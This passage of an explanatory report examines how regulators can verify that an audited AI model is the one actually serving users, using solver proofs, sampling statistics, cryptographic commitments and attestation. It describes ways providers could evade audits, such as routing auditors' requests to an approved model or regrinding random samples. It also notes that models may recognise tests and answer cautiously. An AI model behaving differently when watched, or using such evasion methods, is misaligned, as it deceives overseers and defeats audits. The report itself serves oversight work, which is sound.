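| Within a tolerance on a region | The outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a stated region | Proof by a solver |
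| Equal in distribution | Both versions give each possible answer with the same probability, on prompts from a stated source | Statistical tests, which can reveal a difference but can't prove there is none |
| Indistinguishable on a test set | No difference appeared on the inputs tried | A record of the tests |

Two scores within the tolerance can still fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, so researchers also use top-1 equivalence. This requires both versions to give their highest score to the same label for every input in the region, but it doesn't guarantee similar scores. If one version gives "refuse" a probability of 0.51 for an applicant and the other gives it 0.99, the decisions match but the scores differ by 0.48.

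Equality in distribution suits models that answer at random. Two chatbots that each recommend package A half the time and package B the other half are equal in distribution, although their answers to a single request will match only half the time.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver is a program that searches for values meeting a set of mathematical conditions. To check a tolerance ε, the auditor gives the solver both networks and has it search for an input x in the region X such that |f_D(x) − f_A(x)| > ε. If the solver finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running both networks on it. If it proves that none exists, the versions agree to within ε throughout the region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that an ordinary test checks only one specific input.

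Most of this research concerns ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The search is hard because a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "off" and "on", each with a different formula for the output. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks are top-1 equivalent is coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for equivalence within a tolerance. This means no known method is fast for every pair of networks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

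Solvers avoid trying every combination by calculating a range that must contain the output. Suppose the lender's network multiplies an applicant's debt ratio by 2.0, a compressed copy multiplies it by 1.9, and the ratio can be anything from 0 to 1. The original's output ranges from 0 to 2.0, and the copy's from 0 to 1.9. A solver that treats these ranges separately can conclude only that the difference lies between −1.9 and 2.0. But both networks receive the same debt ratio, so the difference is 0.1 times that ratio and can't exceed 0.1.

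Differential verification uses this fact by tracking the difference through the layers. If W and W′ are the two networks' weights at a layer, x is the first network's input to that layer, and δ is the difference that has built up so far, the new difference is

(W − W′)x + W′δ,

plus any difference between the constants that the layers add. The first term comes from the changed weights, and the second carries the earlier difference forward. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the benefit with two networks that have the same weights. The tracked difference starts at zero and stays there, which proves the networks equivalent, while ranges calculated separately grow looser at each layer.

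When the range is still too wide to settle the question, Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, splits the region in half and checks each part. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved equivalence within a tolerance in 352 cases, compared with 175 for a leading general-purpose verifier. The general-purpose verifier found more counterexamples, 110 against 62, so an auditor might want to run both.

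Differential verification works best when the two networks have similar weights, as an original and its compressed copy do. It helps little with a surrogate that the developer trained separately, and not at all with a decision tree, which has no layers to compare with the network's.

Even light compression usually changes some of a network's labels, so Teuber and colleagues consider top-1 equivalence over a large region typically impossible to prove. They propose requiring the same label only where the original network gives its own label a probability of at least δ. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such claims, and the general-purpose verifier proved 18. Some of these proofs guaranteed almost nothing, because they covered only inputs on which the original was at least 99.99999% confident. Such a guarantee would also leave out the lender's borderline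 applicants, for whom the decision is most likely to change.

### How large a network a solver can handle

Many equivalence benchmarks use aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only 300 neurons each. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) has one of the larger recent examples. It compared image classifiers with copies that had up to 15% of the network removed. The classifiers had five layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 10,000 neurons. The researchers let only 30 of each image's 1,024 pixels vary.

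SimCert also relaxes the claim by requiring the outputs to be within ε on at least a stated share of the region, such as 99.99%, instead of all of it. With 5% pruning and a tolerance of 0.075, this let the 30 pixels vary by up to 0.37 instead of 0.31, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. The share is measured by volume, though, and real images may be concentrated in a tiny part of the region. A certificate for 99.99% of the region therefore doesn't mean that the versions agree on 99.99% of the images people submit.

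Li and colleagues leave Transformers to future work. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verifying any property of a network with more than a few million neurons is still difficult.

If an auditor can prove that two versions' outputs are close, other results about one version can carry over to the other. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes how to do this for a pruned model. If every output differs from the original's by at most τ, the gap between two outputs can differ by at most 2τ. Suppose τ is 0.05, and an auditor proves that the pruned model scores "refuse" at least 0.12 above "approve" for everyone in some group. The original must then also score "refuse" above "approve" for everyone in that group, since the gap can shrink by at most 0.10. Unlike a disagreement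 rate, this bound holds for every input in the region it covers, so it can support a claim that a defect is absent there.

Software can also check much larger models when the two versions are meant to perform the same calculation with the same weights. For example, one program might compute AB + AC and another A(B + C). A checker can use the rules of algebra to turn one into the other without considering any particular input. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) applies this approach to models written in different software frameworks and searches for new rules during the check. The approach could help a developer whose audit version runs the production weights in special software that records activations. It can't show that a surrogate matches its original, because the two perform different calculations.

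### Proofs about interpretable stand-ins

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) come closest to proving that an interpretable version of a language model matches the original. They study transcoders and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder translates a layer's activations into a small number of active features, then approximately reconstructs the activations from those features.

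The researchers first tested whether the same features stay active after harmless rewording. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features related to pathogens. After one word was replaced with a synonym, the strongest features were about workplace culture instead, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, roughly eight or nine of the 20 strongest features remained after a one-word synonym swap at the worst-affected layer. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about two remained.

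They then calculated how far each stand-in could be from the layer it imitates:

1. They chose a sentence and listed synonyms for its words.
2. They built a region around the resulting activations at each layer, which also includes points between the actual sentences.
3. They searched for the input in this region that made the stand-in and the original differ most. The largest difference they found is a lower limit on the worst case.
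4. A verifier then looked for the smallest tolerance it could prove for the whole region, which gives an upper limit.

At one of GPT-2's early layers, the verifier proved that the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction was typically within 1 of the original on every activation. Rewording a sentence changes the model's own activations by similar amounts. At later layers, the upper and lower limits on the reconstruction error both rose, so an imprecise verifier doesn't fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff argue that the sparse autoencoders for these layers may be too inaccurate to interpret.

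Training a sparse autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in mind cut the upper limit by about 90% at the most closely studied layer. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be guaranteed to survive rewording. Part of the instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. Most are for GPT-2, though the researchers also checked stand-ins for larger models, including Gemma 2 2B, which has more than two billion weights. To cover a whole model, every activation that one layer could produce must fall within the region checked for the next. At the same closely studied layer, the region was still about five times too small. A regulator therefore could not obtain a proof of this kind that an interpretable version of even GPT-2, a model from 2019,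 gives the same answers as the original.

### Counting disagreements in a sample

An auditor who can't get a proof can run both versions on randomly chosen inputs and count how often they disagree. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

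If 3,000 tests produce no disagreement, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs. One disagreement in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests. To show with the same confidence that the versions disagree on no more than one input in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a disagreement.

The tests must be independent draws from the inputs that matter. Three hundred rewordings of each of ten questions make 3,000 queries, but they could all miss the same fault. The limit on the disagreement rate is also weaker for small groups. If a minority makes up 2% of the lender's applicants, a random sample of 3,000 includes only about 60 of them, and finding no disagreement among those 60 limits the group's rate to 5% at best.

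When disagreements are common, the auditor has to estimate their rate instead of looking for the first one. The number of samples needed grows with 1/g², where g is the gap between the rates the auditor wants to tell apart. Distinguishing a 4% rate from a 5% rate takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

Comparing 10,000 pairs of long answers could take a lot of expert time. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to a developer it doesn't trust. In the simplest method, the auditor draws the 10,000 inputs, the developer reports whether the two versions disagree on each, and the auditor rechecks a random selection. To move the reported disagreement rate by one percentage point, the developer would have to misreport at least 100 results. By the 3/n rule, rechecking 300 results gives the auditor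 about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was misreported.

This becomes harder if honest people grade answers differently. Suppose the auditor and the developer disagree on 0.4% of the pairs. In Couteau and colleagues' analysis, the usable gap shrinks by twice that amount, from 1 percentage point to 0.2. The number of pairs the developer must grade grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it would be about 25 times as large. Clear grading rules can therefore save more effort than a faster method of comparison.

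### Comparing sets of answers

A language model that chooses words at random often gives different answers to the same prompt, so counting mismatched answers can make two copies of the same model look different. A two-sample test instead checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test to check companies that sell access to openly available models. A company might save money by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), or alter the model without telling customers.

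The test sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model. It scores the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same word or character. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

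Without steering, the chatbot recommends accounting packages A, B and C with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If we treat each recommendation as a single word, two answers from the unsteered model match 38% of the time. With steering, the probabilities are 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13, and two answers match 43% of the time. An answer from the unsteered model matches one from the steered model 35% of the time. The MMD is 0.38 + 0.43 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.11. It would be zero if the two distributions were equal.

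Even two samples from the same model rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large the MMD can be by chance. The researchers repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the reference model and calculated the MMD between them. If only 1% of these comparisons give a value as large as the one for the service, the auditor has good evidence of a real difference.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials. It could also detect a small amount of further training on code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, a difference many users would consider harmless.

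In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, and it failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints, or 35%, failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one differed from the reference about as much as a different model would. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that none of the companies saw the work before publication.

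A failed test doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. A lower-precision copy, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings could each cause a failure. The MMD was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems.

The test can also miss differences because it compares answers one position at a time. Suppose one version writes "approve, safe" half the time and "refuse, risky" the other half, while another writes "approve, risky" half the time and "refuse, safe" the other half. Each word is equally common in its position for both versions, so the MMD is zero even though the versions attach opposite risk ratings to the same decision. An auditor could catch this by comparing whole answers, but this would take far more samples because long answers rarely repeat exactly.

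A regulator could use the audit version's answers as the reference and compare the public service's answers with them. It could also compare the service's answers this month with last month's to look for an unannounced update. If the audit version is a surrogate or runs in a different mode, the regulator should expect some difference in answers and will need to decide how much is acceptable.

### Audits of substituted models

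Later work found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would do as well if it couldn't detect quantization at all. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model when a reputable provider served one of them, and concluded that differences in the software running a model can produce false results. A few of the 2024 failures may therefore reflect different software rather than a different model.

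Providers can also make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a provider does this for a randomly chosen 10% of requests, the expected MMD is 1% of what it would be if the provider replaced the model completely. In the accounting example, replacing the unsteered model with the steered one would give an MMD of 0.11 if done for every request, but about 0.001 if done for 10% of them. A test with a few hundred answers would probably miss a distance that small.

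### Rounding and other harmless differences

The same weights can give different outputs because computers round their calculations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits long sums among many parallel units and may combine the results in a different order on each run. Using different hardware or software can also change the order.

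These errors are usually tiny, but a single changed word can alter the rest of the answer. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the reference model follow the service's answer. At every word, the method compares the scores that the two versions give to the possible next words, then feeds the service's chosen word to both, so an early difference can't lead the two versions to write different answers.

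Over many answers, these comparisons form a distribution of distances. With rounding alone, the distribution is stable and most distances are small. Lower precision spreads the distribution out, and a different model typically produces much larger distances. The provider has to supply its scores for each word. In this scheme, it would also prove the comparison cryptographically so that the weights stay secret.

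Auditors can set a threshold by first measuring harmless variation. They would run the reference weights on each type of hardware and software the provider may legitimately use, and record the distances between runs. If 99% of the distances are below 0.004, a threshold of 0.004 gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. Leaving out a legitimate setup would make false alarms more common, while treating very low precision as harmless could hide a real change.

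The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of tests the auditor runs. At a 1% false alarm rate per test, an auditor who tested 31 honest endpoints once each would have about a 27% chance of wrongly accusing at least one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin reduced this risk by repeating each test on ten samples and failing an endpoint only if at least half of the results exceeded the threshold.

A threshold based on rounding shows whether a difference is larger than expected, but not whether it matters. With enough data, a test can detect a change too small to affect anyone. The lender's regulator should therefore set a separate limit on changed decisions, based on the harm they could cause.

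A passing result is informative only if the test could have detected the change in question. Before the audit, the auditor can try the test on versions known to differ, such as a lower-precision copy or an earlier checkpoint, and publish how often it detects the difference.

### When the tests don't resemble ordinary use

All these sampling methods support conclusions only about inputs like those the auditor used. If a hidden trigger appears in one in a billion ordinary requests, three million random tests will almost certainly miss it.

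A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators have already found suspicions of being tested in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. If the audit version and the deployed version both recognise the auditor's prompts, they may give matching cautious answers but differ from each other with real customers. More prompts of the same kind would make the disagreement limit look tighter without correcting this error.

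The developer may also recognise the test. It could send requests from the auditor's account to the approved model and everyone else's to another. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell an auditor's requests from a customer's. In their example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor detects 1% of the dishonest answers, with no false alarms. Each request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of detection. If the provider can identify the auditor's requests, it can answer them all honestly, and sending more may not expose it.

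They also assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money, and exclude one that would spend more to deceive an auditor. This assumption is reasonable for a company secretly selling a cheaper model, but less reasonable for a developer trying to hide a dangerous capability from a regulator.

Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts, spreading requests over several weeks and drawing prompts from real use, with private details removed. Couteau and colleagues note that model owners have tuned models to the data used in evaluations. Their analysis assumes that the developer makes no changes after the auditor collects the test data. For computer-generated prompts, they suggest taking the random numbers from a public source, such as a lottery draw, so that neither side can select favourable cases. The results would still apply only to prompts like the generated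 ones.

In theory, two models can also differ in ways that no feasible test would find. An auditor who suspects deception therefore needs both the answers and evidence of which weights and settings produced them.

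## Proving which version is running

Comparing two versions' answers can show that the versions differ, but it can't prove which weights produced an answer. British officials faced a similar problem before large language models existed. They had reviewed a supplier's software and wanted to know whether the country's telecoms networks were running the same software.

### Huawei's source code and the software in use

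The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. It belonged to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but its staff needed British security clearance, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products it examined. The staff looked for security flaws in Huawei's source code, the text its programmers write. Network equipment runs a binary, a program that a build process produces from source code. A review of the source code therefore applies to a network only if the installed binary came from that code.

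Reproducible builds let an inspector check which version is running. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets the same binary, so the inspector can build a copy and compare it with the installed one. HCSEC used a slightly looser standard called binary equivalence, which allowed small differences if Huawei could easily explain them.

More than eight years after the centre opened, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that it still couldn't be confident that the binaries in British networks were built from the reviewed code. Huawei had achieved a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. Tests of further products exposed faults in the build process. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some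 tools could produce different results from the same code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had verified eight product builds. But each was still a "bespoke project" instead of a routine result of Huawei's process, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. Britain's four operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse different code for each operator.

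According to the following year's report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei supplied eight builds that met the standard during 2020. It had promised to meet the standard for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. It had warned in 2019 that a match between source code and binary gives no assurance of quality or security.

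An AI developer with poor records could have the same trouble without intending to deceive anyone, because it might not know which checkpoint, numerical precision or system prompt a particular server was using. A regulator of a hosted model also has less to examine than HCSEC did. HCSEC could compare its own build with the binary in an operator's equipment, but a hosted model stays on the provider's servers and outsiders see only its answers.

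### From a committed model to a live answer

Cryptographers have proposed a way to link an audited model to those answers without revealing the weights. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual procedure, which would work as follows for the hypothetical lender:

1. The lender finishes training and sends the regulator a commitment to the model.
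2. The regulator audits the model, and the lender proves that the committed model produced the audit results.
3. If the model passes, the regulator signs the commitment and publishes it.
4. With each decision on a real application, the lender supplies evidence that the committed model produced it.
5. The applicant, or someone acting for them, checks the evidence against the published commitment.

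Step 4 prevents a provider that uses a biased model for the public from substituting an unbiased one during an audit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this substitution fairwashing.

A simple commitment is c = Hash(m, r), where m is the model file and r is a random number. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly find a different model that produces the same c. It is hiding if c reveals nothing about m. Hiding requires the random number. If the lender committed to its cutoff score of 0.60 without one, a borrower could hash 0.01, 0.02 and so on until a result matched the commitment.

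A commitment alone shows only that the lender has fixed something. The regulator must trust the hash function and make sure the commitment covers everything that affects a decision. If it covers the weights but not the cutoff, the lender can raise the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.65 without breaking the commitment. For a language model, *Seal, Then Sample* proposes that a registry also record the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for choosing each word, the scales used for rounding and the version of the proof software.

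### Fresh data after the commitment

The order of the first two steps matters because passing an audit on data the developer knew beforehand doesn't guarantee similar results on fresh data, as Luck and colleagues show. Proving that the audited and deployed models are identical doesn't solve this, because the same model can do well on one dataset and badly on another.

The lender should commit to its model before the regulator chooses the test data, so that the lender cannot adjust the model to suit the data. For example, the lender might commit on 1 March, and the regulator might then draw 3,000 applications at random from those that arrive during the rest of the month. The test data must be independent of both the model and its training data, so it should not come from a public benchmark or from records that the lender already holds.

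Under these conditions, the 3/n rule applies to the committed model's bad decisions on similar applications. A commitment also lets the auditor enforce Couteau and colleagues' assumption that the owner doesn't change the model once data collection begins.

The regulator can't safely reuse applications to audit the lender's next model if the lender has learned much about them, so each audit needs new data. This may be expensive if experts have to judge every answer. The regulator could instead keep checking decisions after deployment. OATH, a 2024 system by Franzese and others, did this for group fairness, meaning similar treatment of different groups of people. Luck and colleagues list it among the few schemes that keep checking during deployment, for instance with customers' help.

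### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. Here, the statement is "the model behind commitment c gives answer y to input x", and the evidence is the model. An honest lender can always convince the regulator of a true statement, but a lender has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. The regulator learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

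To produce such a proof, software rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations. For example, one unit of the lender's network gave 2.2 for an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and three late payments, so its equation is 0.5w₁ + 3w₂ = 2.2. The lender proves that the committed weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy this equation without revealing their values, 2.0 and 0.4.

The proof doesn't reveal the weights, but anyone who saw enough of the unit's results could still work out the weights. The lender should therefore disclose only the final decision, though even that reveals a little about the model.

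The main disadvantage is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. They report that zkLLM, a system designed for language models, needs about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion weights. These proof systems also work with whole numbers, while AI chips are built for floating-point numbers, which they round as they calculate, so a developer has to convert the model before proving anything about it.

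The regulator has to trust the mathematics and the software that generates the equations, but not the lender's staff or computers. If the equations leave out a rule or allow too much rounding error, a valid proof may cover a calculation the model wouldn't perform. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a mathematical construction by Or Zamir in which small errors at each layer, all within the permitted limits, steer the network's final result.

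Some proof systems also depend on public parameters, and whoever generates them may learn a secret that makes it possible to forge proofs. The regulator therefore shouldn't let the lender generate them alone. *Seal, Then Sample* used test parameters generated in-house, which are adequate for measuring speed but not for a real audit.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Attestation is much cheaper because the model runs almost normally. The lender loads it into a protected area of a chip, which calculates a hash of the software and weights and signs the result with a secret key. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the audited version. Camargo suggests that the signed statement should take the form

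R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t),

where K is the signing key, H is a hash function, θ is the weights, I is any steering or filtering policy, S is the sampling settings, C is the serving software and t is the time. If the provider of the shopkeeper's chatbot later added software that favoured accounting package B, H(I) would change even though the weights stayed the same. Camargo also wants providers to record policy changes in a log that outsiders can check for tampering.

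Guo and colleagues put the slowdown from this kind of protection at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chip. They object that the protection ties providers to particular Nvidia hardware, and that companies using other chips, such as Google's, would need a costly redesign.

With attestation, the regulator has to trust that the chip's maker designed the protected area well and kept its signing keys safe. It also has to trust that nobody with physical access to the machine can defeat the protection. A statement from one server doesn't cover the provider's other servers. To link a decision to the audited model, the protected software could sign each answer, and the applicant's software could reject any answer without a valid signature.

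Camargo points out that attestation can show that a declared policy ran, but not that the policy is fair or legal. In the chatbot example, an attestation could accurately identify the software even if that software favours package B. Someone would still have to inspect the software and decide whether the practice was acceptable.

### Checking a random sample

Proving every step of every answer is too expensive for a large service, so recent systems check only a sample. If a fraction f of the steps are wrong and the regulator checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong step is

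1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5% of the steps are wrong, 60 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. The number of checks needed depends on the share of wrong steps, so 60 are enough whether the calculation has 10,000 steps or 10 billion. But a dishonest provider would try to make that share as small as possible. If 0.1% of the steps are wrong, 60 checks have about a 6% chance of finding one.

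The three systems from 2026 sample different things. IMMACULATE, from Guo and colleagues, samples requests. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. While answering, it records and commits to its scores for the possible next words. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the answers. The provider then has to prove how far its recorded scores, which it can no longer replace, were from those of the committed model.

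Guo and colleagues report that this reduces the capacity of a service by only about 1%. Their estimate of about 3,000 audits was for a provider that cheats on 10% of requests. Detecting one that cheats on one request in 1,000 would take about 300,000 audits. The method is therefore suited to catching a company that saves money with a cheaper model, but would probably miss one that treats a few people differently.

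Anchuri and colleagues check a sample of the calculation behind a single answer. The provider commits to all the activations the model produced, in a way that lets it later reveal any one of them with evidence that it is the value originally committed. The verifier picks a random output neuron and checks that its activation follows from the committed weights and the previous layer's activations. The verifier then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

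Checking randomly chosen neurons worked poorly. Differences between two models mostly appeared in the later layers, so checks in the early layers usually passed even when the answer was wrong. A path back to the input always includes the later layers and ends at data the provider can't change.

Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the method detected every substitution of a model that behaved very differently. The researchers' attempts to forge activations that would pass the checks failed. But their main mathematical guarantee covers only a provider that swaps in a substantially different model, not one that tampers with the calculation in a cleverer way. The method also reveals some activations and weights, which a developer may not want to make public.

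The same paper describes a check that needs less computation and works when two servers run the model and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the servers compare their results halfway through the calculation, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a calculation with a million steps, about 20 comparisons narrow the disagreement to one step, which the regulator can compute itself. The second server could belong to an auditor who holds a copy of the committed model, although the developer would have to trust the auditor with the weights.

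*Seal, Then Sample* comes closest to full proofs and tested the largest model. The provider splits the calculation into parts and commits to the numbers that pass between them. It then proves the two parts that connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer, plus a random sample of the others.

The researchers split the calculation for Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, into 163 parts and proved five of them. Preparing and committing to the model took 5.4 hours, which a provider would do once per version. The inference took 13.5 hours because the software used whole numbers and ran mostly on a single processor thread. The proof took another 21 minutes, and checking it took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. The model could handle only eight tokens of text in this setup, so the test demonstrated scale but did not provide a usable service.

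| System | Models tested | Reported cost | What it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | Dense language models and ones that use only some of their weights for each word | About 1% of the service's capacity | Widespread use of a cheaper model or lower precision, and inflated bills | Probably misses rare cheating |
| Anchuri and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds per proof | Use of a model that behaves very differently | Reveals some internal values |
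| *Seal, Then Sample* | Up to Llama-2-70B | 21 minutes per proof for the largest model, after 13.5 hours of inference | Errors in the parts it proves | Proved only 5 of 163 parts |

*Seal, Then Sample* comes from researchers at TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method commercially, but it is clear about how little its 70B test covers. The test checked five parts, three of them chosen at random from the 161 that don't touch the prompt or the answer, so a single wrong part among those 161 had a 1.9% chance of being detected. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. A provider could cheat with very few wrong parts by inventing an intermediate result and calculating everything after it correctly.

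Proving more parts covers more of the model but takes longer. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of 47 parts took 4.6 minutes, and proving all 47 took 21 minutes. Combining 12 requests in one proof reduced the proving time per request from 99 seconds to 15. But all 12 requests then share one random sample, so the regulator doesn't get 12 separate chances to catch the provider.

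A large fine could make up for a low chance of detection. If the chance were 1.9%, a fine of more than 54 times the gain from cheating would deter a provider that cares only about money. If the regulator audited only one request in ten, the fine would have to be more than 537 times the gain.

### Why the random choice must come last

A random sample is useful only if the provider can't predict or influence it. Some proof systems avoid back-and-forth messages between the two sides by calculating the sample from the provider's commitments. A dishonest provider can then make up an intermediate result, see which parts the calculation selects, and change the result slightly and try again if any of those parts are wrong.

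*Seal, Then Sample* measured how easy this is on GPT-2. If two of 25 parts are wrong and the regulator samples 10, it should catch the provider 65% of the time. But each new attempt took the provider 12.5 milliseconds, and it needed about three attempts on average to find a selection that missed both wrong parts, so it could avoid detection in less than a twentieth of a second.

The remedy resembles the one for audit data. The provider must commit to the whole calculation before anyone knows the random choice, which could come from the regulator or a public source of random numbers. The provider must also register only one commitment for each request. Otherwise, it could register 100 in advance and use whichever one suited the random choice. *Seal, Then Sample* includes software for accepting an outside random choice, but a real service would still need to build the registry.

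### The missing link to a surrogate

If the audit version exposes the production weights, these tools can provide evidence that the public service runs those same weights. They are less useful for a surrogate, because proving which model produced an answer doesn't show that another model resembles it. The lender could commit to both its network and a short decision tree, and prove that each produced its own answers, without showing that the tree imitates the network. The regulator also needs either proof that the lender derived the tree from the committed network or a measurement of how often the two agree.

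A proof of derivation would have to show that the lender collected the committed network's decisions on stated inputs, trained a surrogate on them using an agreed procedure, and obtained this particular tree. None of the systems described here provides such a proof for a surrogate, and it is unclear whether anyone has built one. Training takes far more computation than producing a single answer, but Anchuri and colleagues note that developers train models rarely and could tolerate a slower proof. Even a valid proof of derivation wouldn't establish fidelity, since the agreed procedure can produce a tree that imitates the network poorly.

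A simpler version of this problem arises in *Seal, Then Sample*, where the proofs apply to a whole-number conversion of the model. A commitment to the converted model doesn't show that it behaves like the original. In an early attempt, the conversion rounded TinyLlama's internal values too heavily, and the model wrote nonsense. The researchers could still have produced valid proofs that this broken model had calculated its answers correctly. After they fixed the rounding, the converted model and the original agreed on the most probable next word in about 85% of 334,705 test positions. If a provider answered customers with the original but produced its proofs with the converted version, the proofs would not show how the provider had calculated the answers customers received.

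Ten runs of the conversion with the same settings produced matching fingerprints for the weights and rounding scales, although the converted model's answers still varied occasionally on a graphics chip. An auditor with the original weights could therefore repeat the conversion and compare the fingerprints, much as HCSEC compared binaries. The same check could work for a decision tree if the lender disclosed the training inputs and random choices. It would be harder for a neural surrogate, because small rounding differences during training can lead to different weights.

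The regulator can measure how often the surrogate agrees with the lender's network without a record of how the surrogate was made. The lender would commit to its network and hand over the surrogate, and only then receive fresh inputs from the regulator. The regulator could run the surrogate itself, so the lender would have to prove only the network's answers. At zkLLM's 15 minutes per proof, a network of comparable size would need about 75 hours to prove its answers to 300 inputs. If the two models agreed on all 300, that would be enough to put an upper bound of 1% on the disagreement rate. Proving answers to 3,000 inputs would take about a month. This may be practical for an occasional audit, but not after every update.

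If the regulator also wanted to use bridges to test whether a sparse surrogate works the same way as the network, the lender would have to prove that the activations came from the committed network.

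## What the law lets a regulator demand

No one can prove which model is running without the developer's cooperation, and the developer may prefer not to cooperate. A regulator may then have to rely on what the law lets it demand. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the weights of an advanced model. But the Act's access provisions don't clearly require the developer to build an interpretable version for inspectors, or to prove that the version they inspect is the one in service.

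### Requests for information

The Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, separately from systems with a high-risk use, such as credit scoring. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about what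 models can do and how developers trained them.

The Commission has sent requests for information since August 2026. It could request a list of model versions, the system prompt, or the results of the developer's own comparison of two versions, but such a request would not give inspectors a model to test.

### Access to the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model. It may do so to assess the developer's compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the office must consult a board of national representatives.

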